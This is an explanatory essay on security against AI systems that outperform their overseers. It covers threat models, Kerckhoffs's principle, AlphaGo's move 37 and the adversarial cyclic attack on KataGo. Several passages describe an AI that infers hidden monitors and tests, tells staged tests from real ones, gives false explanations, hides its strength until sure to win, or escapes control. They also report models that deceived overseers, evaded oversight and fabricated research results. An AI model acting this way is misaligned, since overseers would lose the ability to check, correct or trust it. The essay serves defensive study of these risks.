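# Security against AI systems that outperform their overseers

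## What a defence assumes about its attacker

Computer security protects computers, and whatever they hold or control, from people who would misuse them. AI safety is the study of how to keep AI systems from doing harm, including unintended harm. The two fields overlap when an AI system outperforms its overseers at a task on which their safety depends, such as finding flaws in software or talking a guard into opening a door. Security engineers have long experience with attackers about as able as themselves, but very little with attackers who are better at the job than any human.

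Every defence relies on something that its attacker cannot do. Human defenders have mostly had a fair idea of what that was, because their attackers were human too. In *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, a paper from the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory, Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025) describe how military analysts could judge what a rival might invent by looking at what their own scientists could do. They suspect that this method no longer works. AI systems can explore approaches that no person has thought of, and no theory predicts what 100,000 of them might find together on a supercomputer.

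### Threat models

A *threat model* is a statement of who the attacker is, what it wants and what it can and cannot do. *Guidelines for Writing RFC Text on Security Considerations* (Rescorla and Korver, 2003) explains the idea to the engineers who draft internet standards. A threat model should cover the attacker's information, computing power and control over the system. It lists the threats that the designer cares about and explicitly excludes others. Some threats have to be excluded because an attacker with enough money and patience can break nearly any system, and a designer who tries to counter every threat will never finish.

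In the usual threat model for the internet, the attacker controls almost the whole network between two computers and can read, delete, alter and forge messages, but does not control the computers themselves. Rescorla and Korver call protection "extraordinarily difficult" when the attacker does control one of the computers, though a good design can limit the damage.

Everyday defences have threat models too, even if nobody writes them down. A door lock works only if the burglar has no key, can't pick the lock before somebody walks past, and has no other way in. Rescorla's *SSL and TLS*, a textbook on secure internet connections, describes an unbreakable safe in an office where somebody has planted a video camera. The attacker can read the papers whenever their owner takes them out, without opening the safe.

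A password relies on the attacker not guessing it, and the defender can calculate how many guesses that might take. Eight random lowercase letters allow about 209 billion combinations, and a computer trying a billion a second would get through them in three and a half minutes. Twenty random characters, drawn from digits and upper- and lowercase letters, would take the same computer about 2 × 10^19 years. But people rarely choose passwords at random, which makes possible the *dictionary attack* that Rescorla and Korver describe. The attacker records one exchange in which a user proves knowledge of the password, then tries a list of common words until one produces the same response.

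In a code review, one programmer reads another's changes before they go into a program. This protects the program only if the author can't write a harmful change that the reviewer would read and approve. The strength of this defence can't be calculated, because it depends on how skilled the reviewer is compared with the author. A skilled enough author can get a harmful change approved even when the reviewer can see every line.

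A more skilled attacker has almost no advantage against the twenty random characters, provided the software that checks them is sound, and some advantage against the lock. It may defeat the code review entirely, because only a lack of skill stood in the way. When the attacker's skill is unknown, security therefore depends heavily on whether a defence relies on a limit to that skill or on a limit that skill does not change.

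### Superhuman at what?

*Superhuman* means better than the best people at a named task. The term applies only to that task, so a pocket calculator is superhuman at long division. The *overseer* is the person, team or AI model responsible for checking a system and stopping it. The *capability gap* is how much better the system is than its overseer at a given task. The gap can be wide for one task and reversed for another. For example, an overseer who could never write a program to break into a server may still control physical access to it.

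Overseers can often confirm that a system succeeded without knowing how. *Verifiable performance* is success that a fixed test can confirm. The rules of Go determined that the program AlphaGo had won its games, regardless of what experts thought of its moves, and proof-checking software can accept a proof that no mathematician has followed. But a fixed test covers only the requirements that someone thought to list. A program can meet all of them and also do something else, so an overseer may verify its performance without knowing whether it is safe.

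Attackers also benefit when solutions are easy to check. Generous and colleagues give the example of searching for a faster way to factor large numbers, which would break some widely used encryption. Six mathematicians at $20,000 a month each might produce one promising idea in a year, at a cost of roughly a million dollars. AI agents could generate and test a thousand candidate methods in minutes for a few hundred dollars. These figures are rough illustrations, but the argument holds even if they are far off. Each AI attempt can have a tiny fraction of the human team's chance of success, because the attacker needs only one success and will recognise it at once.

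### Outside attackers and inside systems

A superhuman AI system can threaten defenders from outside or inside their organisation. An outside attacker, perhaps a criminal or a government, may use one as a tool, or the organisation's own system may act against its overseers. Generous and colleagues worry about both, because AI lets small groups create threats that used to take far more talent, money or time, and because an AI outside human control would be a new class of attacker. It would have its own motives, and there may be nothing anyone could threaten it with.

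An outside attacker starts with whatever the defender exposes to the world, such as a login page, an email address or a copy of software that anyone can buy. An AI system on the inside starts with the access its overseers gave it to do its job, which may include source code and passwords. The cryptographer Bruce Schneier makes the general point in *Secrets and Lies* that insiders have much more access than outsiders. The usual internet threat model doesn't cover the inside system, because it assumes there is no hostile system on either of the two communicating computers. Many firewalls discard messages that arrive from outside under an inside address, but Rescorla and Korver note that this does nothing to stop an attacker who is already inside.

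Outsiders also have to find out what the defence is, by probing it or by turning someone who knows. Ross Anderson mentions in *Who is the Opponent?*, a chapter of his textbook *Security Engineering*, that American agents caught the drug trafficker "El Chapo" Guzmán after they turned his system administrator. An AI system inside a company may not need an informant. Its training text may include developers' published research on monitoring and containment, and if it writes the company's code, it may have written part of the monitor.

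An outside attacker can retry more easily than an AI system under oversight. A failed login has no consequences for the outsider, who can also rehearse privately on a copy of the target software until something works. The AI system takes a risk with every attempt, because overseers who catch it can shut it down or retrain it. Before giving it real access, they can also test it with thousands of staged temptations, which defenders cannot do with outside attackers. The value of these tests depends on whether the system can tell a staged temptation from a real one. If a single success would put the system beyond its overseers' reach, they would also have no chance to try again.

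Defenders against outsiders also have the advantage that they can use the same kind of AI to look for flaws first. Overseers who do this against an inside system are relying on one AI they cannot fully check to guard another.

### Planning for the worst case

A defence must assume that its attacker will search for its weaknesses, which makes failure far more likely than chance would. *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017), a fictional dialogue from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation, illustrates this with a program that accepts one kilobyte of input. Suppose that 10^100 of the roughly 10^2400 possible inputs make the program misbehave. Somebody typing at random would hit a bad input about once in 10^2300 tries, so even at a billion tries a second they would almost certainly never find one. An attacker who understands the program works out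 which inputs are bad and sends one. Security engineers therefore learn very little from how a system behaves on average, and they design for the worst input that anyone could find.

If the program has no bad inputs at all, the attacker's intelligence doesn't matter. A character in the dialogue describes this situation as "not an arm-wrestling contest". Such a program is a weaker defender's best hope.

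Schneier (2008), in *Inside the Twisted Mind of the Security Professional*, calls the habit of thought behind such design the *security mindset*. Security professionals think about how to make things fail, whereas engineers think about how to make them work. One of his examples is SmartWater, a liquid with a unique identifier that people paint on their valuables to prove ownership. Schneier saw that he could instead paint it on somebody else's valuables and call the police.

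MIRI splits the security mindset into an easier part and a harder one. The easier part, *ordinary paranoia*, is imagining attacks and blocking each of them. The harder part is removing the assumptions a defence depends on. For example, a paranoid programmer might protect a file of users' passwords by hiding it, encrypting it, and then hiding the encryption key somewhere else. The machine can still reconstruct every password, so an attacker might trick it into doing so. Adding more hidden keys probably helps little, because a trick that reads one off the disk will probably read the others too. A better design stores only a *one-way hash* of each password, a scrambled value that is easy to compute from the password but, as far as anyone knows, infeasible to reverse. The computer hashes whatever the user types and compares the result with the stored hash. Copying the file therefore doesn't give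 a thief a password that the machine will accept, although the thief can still guess weak ones.

A programmer who blocks only the attacks they can imagine will lose to an attacker who can imagine more. MIRI applies this lesson to an AI system that improves itself overnight while nobody is watching. MIRI would have the system suspend itself after a set amount of improvement until a programmer approves. As long as the suspension works, the defence doesn't depend on predicting how fast the system will improve.

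Anderson grants that designers can build some components, such as ciphers, to resist all reasonable adversaries. But protecting a complex system against every possible threat would leave it useless or unaffordable. Anderson advises designers to identify the likely opponents, then ask how certain that assessment is and how it might change over the system's lifetime. AI makes those last two questions hard to answer, because a company that installs a security system for fifteen years cannot know what AI capabilities a burglar will be able to rent in year three.

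### Kerckhoffs's principle

In 1883 the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher must cause no trouble if it fell into enemy hands. *Kerckhoffs's principle* is the general rule that a defender should assume the attacker knows the whole design, and keep only the key secret. The American mathematician Claude Shannon built his theory on the same assumption in *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949). He called it "pessimistic and hence safe, but in the long run realistic", because an enemy eventually learns the design.

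A more capable attacker is likely to discover a secret design sooner, because a design is the product of reasoning and a better reasoner may reconstruct it from how the defended system behaves. A random key can't be reconstructed this way, because no reasoning produced it. Defenders can also replace a leaked key in minutes, while a new design may take years. A hidden monitor or an unannounced test is a secret design, so an overseer who relies on one has to expect a capable system to infer that it exists. Overseers need not publish every test, but they should ask what protection would remain if the system had read them all.

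Even a public design with a secret key may depend on the attacker's limits. Shannon distinguished secrecy that survives an enemy with unlimited time and manpower from secrecy that takes too much work to break. Most everyday encryption offers only the second kind, and whether the work is too much depends partly on how good the attacker is at mathematics.

### When the defender builds the attacker

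AI safety researchers adopted the security mindset because their problem has the same structure as a security problem. In MIRI's account, an attacker is dangerous less because it is hostile than because it searches hard for outcomes that the designer did not foresee. A system that pursues a badly chosen goal with great skill will find the designer's oversights as an attacker would, even if it has no ill will.

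Unlike banks guarding against burglars, AI developers build the system they are guarding against. MIRI therefore concludes that the main defence belongs in how the system is built. A system that would do harm if it became vastly more powerful is the wrong system, and its developers should build a different one instead of surrounding the first with clever barriers.

Today's developers train an AI model on examples and rewards, then test it to learn what they have made, whereas MIRI's dialogue treats an AI system as code that a programmer chooses whether to write. Developers can influence a model's aims through training but can't inspect those aims directly, so they need barriers in case the training went wrong.

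The comparison is inexact in other ways. A bank can be sure that burglars exist, but an AI system may never act against anybody, and overseers who treat every system as an enemy lose useful work. Software companies have learned much of what they know about security from break-ins, by repairing the flaw and carrying on. Overseers might be unable to do the same if a system escaped their control.

### The size of the gap

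For games there is a standard measure of the capability gap. An *Elo rating*, which takes its name from the chess master Arpad Elo, is a score of playing strength in which the difference between two ratings gives the expected result. If a win counts 1 and a draw counts ½, the weaker player's expected score per game is

p = 1/(1 + 10^(gap/400))

where the gap is the stronger player's rating minus the weaker player's. For a gap of 400 points the exponent is 1, so p = 1/11, or about 9%. Each further 400 points makes the ratio between the two expected scores ten times more lopsided. Elo ratings compare players only within the pool that produced them, and there is no agreed rating for guarding a server. Even so, an overseer who must win every time should not want to depend on a contest with odds like these.

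By November 2025, AI systems had matched or surpassed people at some tasks that matter to security. Generous and colleagues cite controlled experiments in which large models outperformed people at personalised persuasion, and other research in which models deceived their overseers and hid their true objectives. Models also showed some potential to copy themselves onto rented computers and evade oversight. In mathematics, experts had to work hard to write problems that still challenged the best models. Models have since become more capable, so these results understate what AI can do in late 2026.

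## The argument from AlphaGo

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a Go-playing program from the AI company DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world, by four games to one. Anyone who knew the rules could confirm the result, but even professionals struggled to say why some of the moves were good. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher who co-founded MIRI, argued during the match that people who oppose a superhuman system outside a game would be in a similar but worse position.

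### How AlphaGo chose its moves

Two Go players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. The player who moves second gets points in compensation. In Lee's match this was 7.5 points, according to *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge* (Hassabis, 2016), DeepMind's game-by-game record. The half point makes a draw impossible.

No computer can search every possible game of Go, so AlphaGo narrowed the search with neural networks, programs that learn by adjusting millions of numbers to fit examples. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes a *policy network*, which proposed moves, and a *value network*, which estimated who would win from a given position. According to the survey *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017), DeepMind first trained a policy network to imitate human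 experts. It then had a copy of that network play against randomly chosen earlier versions of itself, and adjusted the copy to favor moves that led to wins. Finally, it trained the value network to predict the winners of such games.

During a match, AlphaGo looked ahead by building a tree of possible continuations. For each move it repeated four steps many thousands of times:

1. Follow the most promising line explored so far.
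2. Add a new position at the end of that line, guided by the policy network that imitates human experts.
3. Estimate the chance of winning from there, by combining the value network's estimate with the result of a quick simulated game.
4. Use the estimate to update the score of every move that led to the position.

This procedure does not reward winning by more points. If one move gives a 95% chance of winning by half a point and another gives an 85% chance of winning by twenty points, AlphaGo would play the first. A human who judges the position by counting territory might think AlphaGo had given up a lead.

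### Move 37

In game 2, AlphaGo played move 37 on the fifth line from the right edge, diagonally next to one of Lee's stones. Players call this a shoulder hit and normally play it closer to the edge. DeepMind's *Innovations of AlphaGo* quotes a saying that the third line brings territory and the fourth brings influence. A shoulder hit on the fifth line invites the opponent to take territory along the fourth, which by conventional teaching gives away too much.

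Michael Redmond, an American professional commentating on the game, put the stone on the demonstration board and then took it off, suspecting that somebody had entered the move wrongly. Dean (2026) recalls in *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later* that the commentators almost unanimously said no human would play it. Lee took more than 12 minutes to reply and went on to lose.

DeepMind's engineers estimated that a human would have played the move about once in 10,000 times. This figure measures how unusual the move was, and a terrible move could have scored just as low. Google, which owns DeepMind, gave the same figure for move 78 of game 4, the move with which Lee beat AlphaGo.

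Today's Go programs, which are much stronger than those of 2016, rate move 37 as good but not decisive. The estimated chance of winning hardly changes around it, other moves were about as good, and Lee's reply was fine. A recent version of KataGo, a leading open-source program, gives the move a probability of about 25% before it searches. Move 37 is therefore evidence only that the best-informed people watching thought a sound move was a mistake.

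Human experts had trouble telling who was ahead in AlphaGo's match against Lee Sedol. Hassabis describes game 1 as neck-and-neck throughout, and in game 5 the commentators kept changing their minds until the very end. After game 2, the Korean professional Yoo Changhyuk blamed Lee's defeat on mistakes he made in overtime. Yudkowsky suspected that Lee had been losing ground for much longer, through slightly imperfect moves that left the board looking even to humans.

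### Yudkowsky's argument

Yudkowsky wrote *Eliezer Yudkowsky on AlphaGo’s Wins* (2016) after game 2 and posted it while AlphaGo was winning game 3. Put as numbered premises and conclusions, the argument is roughly this:

1. The rules of Go settle who has won, so people can establish that a machine is superhuman without understanding how it plays.
2. AlphaGo beat one of the best players, and professionals couldn't recognise some of its moves as strong even after seeing them.
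3. Go is a small domain whose rules people know completely. The real world is far richer, and people know only some of its rules.
4. A system that is superhuman in the real world will therefore find strategies that people neither foresee nor recognise when they see them.
5. People who oppose such a system may therefore learn only at the end that they are losing.

Yudkowsky's example of a rich and poorly understood domain is the brain of a human guard assigned to keep an AI system confined. If Go professionals could misread a board with every stone visible, a guard has little reason to trust their sense that a conversation with the system is going well.

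### Predicting the winner but not the moves

The argument relies on several ideas that Yudkowsky and others had developed before the match. *Vinge's principle* is named after the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who found that he could not write a convincing character much more intelligent than himself. *Vinge's Principle*, an entry in the online AI alignment reference work Arbital, states that in domains too complicated for perfect play, a less intelligent agent can't predict the exact moves of a more intelligent one. If you always knew where the chess computer Deep Blue would move, you could play as well as it did by making those moves yourself.

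The argument shows at most that you can't predict all of a stronger player's moves. You may still be able to predict many of them, such as an obvious recapture. A reader's comment on the Arbital entry also points out that a person could in theory work through Deep Blue's program by hand and get every move right. Nobody has the time to do that, but an AI developer can do something similar by running a second copy of a system and observing what it does. The developer can then learn what the system would do in a given situation, but not why or what would follow from it, and has to guess which situations to try.

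*Vingean uncertainty* means being unable to predict a stronger agent's moves while being confident of the outcome it will reach. It differs from ordinary ignorance. Suppose that on each turn of a chess game, you estimate the probability that Deep Blue will make each legal move. A second player then picks its moves at random according to your probabilities. Your forecast of the next move is the same for both players, but you should expect to lose to Deep Blue and beat the random player. A move you thought unlikely is probably a blunder if the random player makes it, but if Deep Blue makes it, the move is probably good for a reason you missed.

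You can be confident of the outcome of an agent's actions only if you know what it is trying to achieve. DeepMind knew that AlphaGo selected moves for their chance of winning, because its engineers had built the search that way. Developers of today's AI models can't be sure what their models will aim for, so they could face a system when they can predict neither its moves nor the outcome.

An agent has *instrumental efficiency* relative to an observer if the observer can't predict any systematic way its choices fall short of the best available. An efficient agent may still make mistakes, but the observer can't tell which moves are mistakes. Yudkowsky compares this with share prices, which often turn out to have been wrong, though an ordinary investor can't say in advance whether they are too high or too low. If you think X is the best move and an efficient player chooses Y, you should conclude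 that X was worse than you thought or that Y was better.

For a defender, this means that a strange-looking action by a superhuman system is not evidence of incompetence, and that they should expect attacks at least as good as the best one they can think of. Yudkowsky illustrates the second point with an imaginary AI system whose only goal is to make paperclips. If you can see a plan that would produce a certain number of paperclips, you should expect the system to make at least that many, unless the plan has a flaw you have missed. There is no similar way to work out the most it could make.

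### The air conditioner

*Cognitive uncontainability* means that people can't search or imagine all of an agent's options, so it may do something they never considered. More computing power might solve this by letting people consider more options. *Strong uncontainability* means that people would not recognise the agent's strategy as effective even if shown it, because they don't know some of the facts that make it work.

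Yudkowsky illustrates the difference with somebody in the 11th century who wants to know how people in the 21st century will cool their houses. In his example, this person has enough computing power to search vast numbers of designs, but must judge each one with 11th-century knowledge. Running water through the house and letting it evaporate might seem promising, by analogy with sweat. A diagram of an air conditioner would look like nonsense, because the person doesn't know how pressure and heat are related, so they would reject the right answer after finding it.

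A code reviewer would be in the same position if a harmful change depended on an undiscovered fact about the hardware, and reading the code more carefully wouldn't help. According to Arbital's *Advanced agent properties*, strong uncontainability may also mean that people can't set a low upper limit on how well the agent could do.

The 11th-century observer could still switch on an air conditioner and learn that it works. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* allows for this, since it specifies that nobody runs the machine or explains it. An overseer who can't judge a plan by reading it might therefore test it on an isolated copy of the system it would affect, or demand an explanation. But a test only shows the effects that somebody measures, and a hostile AI may give a false explanation.

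### Game 4

Lee won a game against AlphaGo the day after Yudkowsky's essay appeared. IT Brew's *where does alphago go now* (2025) describes how Lee wedged a white stone between two black ones at move 78. AlphaGo, which had held a strong position for the first half of the game, replied with a mistake and lost at move 180.

Yudkowsky then added a note that the loss had "at least partially invalidated" the essay. He had laughed at the idea that professionals could spot AlphaGo's mistakes, but some of the moves that looked stupid were stupid. He now described AlphaGo as "superhuman with bugs". He also conceded that the even-looking games might come from a quirk of AlphaGo's search method and be weak evidence about superhuman play in general. He proposed the name *Kasparov Window*, after the chess champion Garry Kasparov, for the range in which a machine is partly superhuman but still flawed enough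 for a person to understand, exploit and sometimes beat. He wrote that the window might be wider than he had thought.

This weakens the claim about efficiency more than the claim about recognition. In game 5, AlphaGo made another odd move early on. Redmond thought its move 48 looked like the mistake in game 4, while Hassabis wrote that an early move that looked like an error could have been creative and effective. AlphaGo won that game. Even professionals who knew AlphaGo had bugs couldn't reliably tell a bug from a good move.

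The Kasparov Window did not close permanently. Today's Go programs are still weakest in sharp tactical fights, where a top professional sometimes calculates better, and researchers have built players that beat strong programs by exploiting particular flaws. The Korean journalist 권 (2026) reported in *AI 넘은 申의 한 수… ‘인간지능’ 희망을 봤다* that Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, lost the first game of a July 2026 match against KataGo and won the next two. If Shin had a head start, his wins do not show that the gap between top players and Go programs has narrowed.

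A security team may spend years dealing with AI systems that are better than people at some tasks and worse at others. A reader's comment on *Advanced agent properties* complains that Arbital shifts between this picture and one in which AI systems are extremely powerful. The commenter says most of the difficulty arises in the mixed case, and wants controls that work across the whole range. A defender can't count on the attacker having bugs, but it is worth looking for them.

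### Did anyone learn to judge the moves?

A year later, professionals could to some extent recognise strategies that they couldn't recognise on the day. Before AlphaGo, textbooks criticised an early invasion at the corner's "3-3 point" because it gave the opponent too much influence. AlphaGo played it but left out some of the usual follow-up moves, and at least one professional soon tried the idea in an official game. Kim Jiseok, one of Korea's best players, used another of AlphaGo's openings in a tournament and won. DeepMind judged that such moves defied conventional theory but proved sound on deeper inspection.

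Professionals already knew all the rules of Go, and with time, examples and a strong program to consult, they could find out why AlphaGo's moves worked. That makes the moves unlike an air conditioner in the 11th century. Go shows strong uncontainability only on a small scale, as Yudkowsky says, and perhaps only for a while.

It is less clear whether people became better at judging moves they had not seen before. Minkyu Shin and colleagues concluded in 2023 that superhuman Go programs had improved professionals' decisions. In *Can superhuman AI help us improve?* (2025), a competitive player who blogs as TuesdayBornWhale interprets the same data as showing that the programs have had minimal effect on how well people play. If that is right, people can copy a machine's discoveries without getting much better at judging its new ones.

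The speed of recognition matters in security. A team that needs three months to understand a new kind of attack will be too late to stop one that takes an afternoon. Three months might be tolerable for reviewing a proposed change to a power station's software, if nobody installs the change until the team has finished.

### Finding out too late

AlphaGo's lead was hidden partly because of how Go works. In Yudkowsky's account, human players facing a stronger opponent give up winning chances they can't see but keep territory they can see, so the board looks even. He calls this a coincidence of the game's structure. It didn't happen in every game in Seoul. In game 3, AlphaGo openly built a large territory and then won the fight that Lee started inside it.

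Better tools can also help an observer tell who is winning. In early 2017 AlphaGo Master, an improved version of AlphaGo, won 60 online games in a row against top players. Analysis with later programs suggests that in many of these games the human was already in serious trouble by the end of the opening. A spectator with a strong program would have known this long before the players did. An overseer could likewise use one AI system to judge whether another is gaining an advantage, but only if the first is good enough at the task and the overseer has reason to trust it.

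People were also late to see how fast AlphaGo was improving. Five months before facing Lee, it had beaten the European champion Fan Hui 5–0. Go Magic's *Lee Sedol vs. AlphaGo What Really Happened in the Match* suggests that this caused little alarm partly because AlphaGo's play looked familiar, with well-known openings and some mistakes. Ke Jie, then the world's top-ranked player, had once put his own chances against AlphaGo at 60 to 70%, according to the Taiwanese journalist 吳 (2026), in *從擊敗棋王到攻克科學難題 DeepMind解密AI學習進化史*. He lost to it 3–0 in May 2017. Go's scoring doesn't explain why people underestimated AlphaGo's progress, and a security team that relies on last year's tests of an AI system could easily make the same mistake.

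### From the board to the world

AlphaGo's developers could simulate Go perfectly, so AlphaGo could practise on an enormous number of games. Nobody can simulate a company or a government that accurately. If the world has rules that people haven't discovered, an AI system has to discover them by experiment, which may be slow, expensive and visible to its overseers.

A richer domain gives a stronger agent more ways to surprise people, but it does not make an agent strong. This is a serious gap in the argument from Go to the real world, which therefore supports only a conditional conclusion. If a system becomes superhuman at acting in the world, people should expect to understand its strategies even less well than professionals understood AlphaGo's.

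A domain can also be so small that superior intelligence is useless in it. Arbital's example is tic-tac-toe, where a perfect player can only draw against a person who knows the basic strategy. Defenders can use this by shrinking the domain. A device that accepts only four commands gives an attacker far fewer options than one that accepts any text.

Arbital also warns that every game and every computer is part of the real world. An AI system that can't win at noughts and crosses might use its own circuits as a radio, get onto the internet and pay a bystander to punch its opponent. The example is deliberately silly, but a defender who restricts the domain has to show that the attacker can't act outside it, which depends on physics and people as well as on the game.

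### Does superhuman skill need a clear score?

Go has deterministic rules and, as Dean notes, a single reward at the end, for a win or a loss. AlphaGo's training depended on that reward. The first premise of Yudkowsky's argument, that people can verify success, may therefore also explain why machines became superhuman at Go. If so, AlphaGo provides little evidence about tasks that nobody knows how to score.

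Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between AI performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. Part of their evidence is an experiment reported in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished research papers, six days, $3,000 of credit for running the model and a separate budget for computing. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the papers' original authors rejected both results, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6 overall. The agents had given up their most ambitious aims within ten hours, and when automated reviewers criticised the research design, the agents mostly added caveats.

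Two papers is a small sample, and the graders knew they were reading an AI system's work. The main agent, Claude Opus 4.8, is also no longer among the strongest models. But other researchers have found much the same. *Into the Unknown* (Welleck, 2026) describes a test in which nine agents each wrote 15 follow-ups to scientific papers. None of the 135 met all the conditions the scientists had set, and 114 failed an integrity check, most often because they reported work that nobody had done or gave numbers that contradicted the records. An overseer may have trouble judging an AI system's work long before the system is superhuman.

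A clear score isn't always enough, either. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports on a test in which models tried to match a training technique that human researchers had recently invented. The models could measure their progress and ran experiments worth thousands of dollars, but the best attempts achieved only 15% of the human technique's gains. Each experiment took considerable time and money, whereas another practice game took AlphaGo almost none, so quick, inexpensive attempts may matter as much as a clear score.

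This evidence shows a gap in 2026, but nobody has shown that it is permanent. Kapoor and colleagues expect AI to keep improving quickly and plan to repeat their tests. But for now, the evidence does not support extending Yudkowsky's argument to every task people do.

### Breaking in is a task with a score

Many attacks share the features that made Go suitable for training. An attempt to take over a computer either succeeds or fails, and an outside attacker with a private copy of the software can repeat that test automatically, millions of times. The objection about clear scores therefore doesn't apply to these attacks, which are the cases that matter most for security.

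Other parts of an attack are harder to practise. An intruder who wants to stay hidden for a year gets no score until the year is over, and can't rehearse without knowing how the defenders watch their network. Trying to persuade a guard to open a door has a clear result, but there may be only one guard and one chance. An attacker could practise on other people, though, and experimenters already score AI persuasion by whether listeners change their minds or give money.

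Success is harder to check in defence than in attack. A month without a detected break-in may mean that nobody got in, or that somebody got in unnoticed. If AI systems improve fastest where success is easy to check, they may become superhuman at breaking in sooner than at judging whether an organisation is safe. Defenders can narrow this gap by turning defence into checkable tasks, such as finding a flaw and confirming that a repair works.

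### What chaos puts out of reach

Some things are impossible for any intelligence to predict. In a *chaotic* system, tiny differences at the start grow exponentially. Heninger (2023), in *You Can’t Predict a Game of Pinball*, works out an example with a frictionless ball bouncing between three disks of radius R that are at least a distance L apart.

Imagine two shots that approach a disk side by side, separated by a tiny distance d. Because the disk is curved, they strike it at angles that differ by at least d/R. Reflection doubles this, so their paths afterwards diverge by at least 2d/R. By the time they have travelled a distance L to the next disk, they are at least 2L/R times as far apart as before. After N bounces,

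separation ≥ (2L/R)^N × d

With R = 2 cm and L = 5 cm, each bounce multiplies the uncertainty by 5. An initial uncertainty of 10^−10 metres, about the width of an atom, grows to 5^12 × 10^−10 metres, or 2.4 cm, after 12 bounces. That is more than the radius of a disk, so nobody can predict whether the ball will hit the next one. Better instruments help very little, because measuring a thousand times more precisely extends the prediction by only about four bounces.

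This limits any attacker whose plan needs a long chain of chaotic events to go exactly right. But Heninger also explains that good pinball players still get high scores by catching the ball on a flipper, aiming it up a ramp that returns it to them, and keeping it away from the disks. A capable attacker would likewise choose routes it can predict and adjust its plan after every step.

Computers are among the most predictable things people have built, since engineers design them to give the same output for the same input. Chaos therefore offers little protection against an attack on software. It may offer more against schemes that depend on how thousands of people react to one another. Defenders can also add unpredictability, as they do with random keys.

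### Later cases

Chess already supported the argument in 2016. Yudkowsky pointed out that chess programs had left the Kasparov Window years earlier, and that his claims about efficiency applied to them unchanged. However, chess has the same main limitation as Go, since it is also a closed game with known rules.

AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, extends the pattern beyond games. In *From games to biology and beyond*, Hassabis (2026) presents AlphaGo as the sign that AI was ready for real scientific problems. Scientists can check a predicted shape against one measured in a laboratory without understanding how AlphaFold made the prediction. This tests predictions against nature, which is closer to the world Yudkowsky had in mind. But AlphaFold has no opponent, so its success provides little evidence about how AI would perform in a contest.

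Kirgis and colleagues list experiments in which agents beat human experts at AI research tasks with a fixed measure of success, such as training a small language model as fast as possible. The agents worked with ordinary software and had no complete set of rules to learn from. In mathematics, AI systems have proved conjectures that had been open for decades, with proofs that software can check.

These cases strengthen the claim that machines can outperform the best people wherever success can be checked, even outside closed games. They give much less support to the claim that people can't recognise a superhuman strategy when they see one, since mathematicians can study a finished proof for as long as they like.

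### Motive

The AlphaGo match is no evidence about whether an AI system would want to harm or deceive anyone. AlphaGo had learned by playing against itself, and Yudkowsky thought it probably had no model of human beings and played Lee as if he were another AlphaGo. It wasn't trying to lull him by hiding its lead. If a sufficiently capable system had aims its developers would reject, Yudkowsky expects it would have reason to hide its strength until it was nearly certain to win. AlphaGo is only an accidental illustration of what that might look like from outside.

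*Advanced agent properties* separates skill from the other things a system would need to resist being switched off. The system would have to know that it is a computer with an off switch, and that being switched off would interfere with its goals. It would also have to plan across different domains, from software to the people who control the power. AlphaGo had none of these abilities, and a system could be far better at Go and still lack them.

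When an outside attacker such as a criminal or a government uses an AI system, the attacker supplies the motive. But a company worried about its own AI system needs separate evidence about what the system aims for, because winning games doesn't show this.

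## How weaker players beat superhuman ones

Lee Sedol found AlphaGo's weakness by himself, in the middle of a game. Hassabis told reporters the loss would help DeepMind find what needed fixing (Fortune, 2016). Researchers have since built programs that search for such weaknesses automatically, and these have beaten Go programs much stronger than the 2016 AlphaGo. A weaker player can also win with a head start, such as an extra piece or more time to think.

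### Training a player to beat one opponent

Like AlphaGo, KataGo learned by playing against itself, a method called *self-play*. This can remove weaknesses, because if one copy finds a way to beat the other, later versions can learn to defend against it. Mathematicians have proved that an idealised form of self-play settles on a strategy no opponent can exploit. But real training stops long before that point, and an opponent that shares all of KataGo's blind spots is unlikely to find them.

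In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang, Gleave and colleagues looked for those blind spots by training an *adversarial policy*, a player that learns to make one particular opponent fail rather than to play well in general. The opponent was a frozen copy of KataGo's strongest network at the time, so it did not learn from its games. The researchers could see which moves it preferred in any position, as can anyone who downloads KataGo, but they did not use the numbers inside the network.

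The adversary trained by playing against the frozen KataGo instead of against itself. It learned only from its own moves, because the aim was to beat KataGo, not to imitate it. Whenever its search reached KataGo's turn, it used KataGo's network to predict the move, whereas a program trained by self-play uses its own network to predict its opponent's moves.

The adversary began by playing at random, and a full-strength KataGo would have beaten it almost every time. Wang and colleagues therefore trained it first against an early version of KataGo and switched to a stronger version whenever the adversary was winning often enough. Once it could beat the strongest network, they gradually increased how far ahead KataGo could search.

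Their first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search, by exploiting a technicality. A game of Go ends when both players pass. The adversary left some stones in KataGo's territory, and KataGo passed without removing them. Under the rules KataGo was using, that territory then didn't count. Training this adversary took 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo. The researchers then barred KataGo from passing while a pass could still change the result, and the adversary lost all 1,000 of its games. They trained a new adversary against the patched program, using about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo, and it found a different weakness.

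### The cyclic attack

In Go, a player captures a connected group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it. Much of the skill is in judging which groups are in danger. KataGo is normally excellent at this, but the 2022 version misjudged groups that formed a closed ring.

The attack goes roughly like this:

1. The adversary places a small group of stones where KataGo will try to surround it.
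2. KataGo surrounds the group, so that its own stones form a ring.
3. The adversary surrounds the ring from outside and gradually occupies the empty points next to it.
4. KataGo plays elsewhere until it is too late, and the adversary captures the whole ring.

Even novices can learn to stop this, but KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and often corrected the estimate only one move before it lost the ring. An overseer who relied on KataGo's confidence would have had almost no warning. The researchers' website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, includes six sample games in which KataGo played without search. The adversary won them by 106.5 to 137.5 points on a board with 361 intersections.

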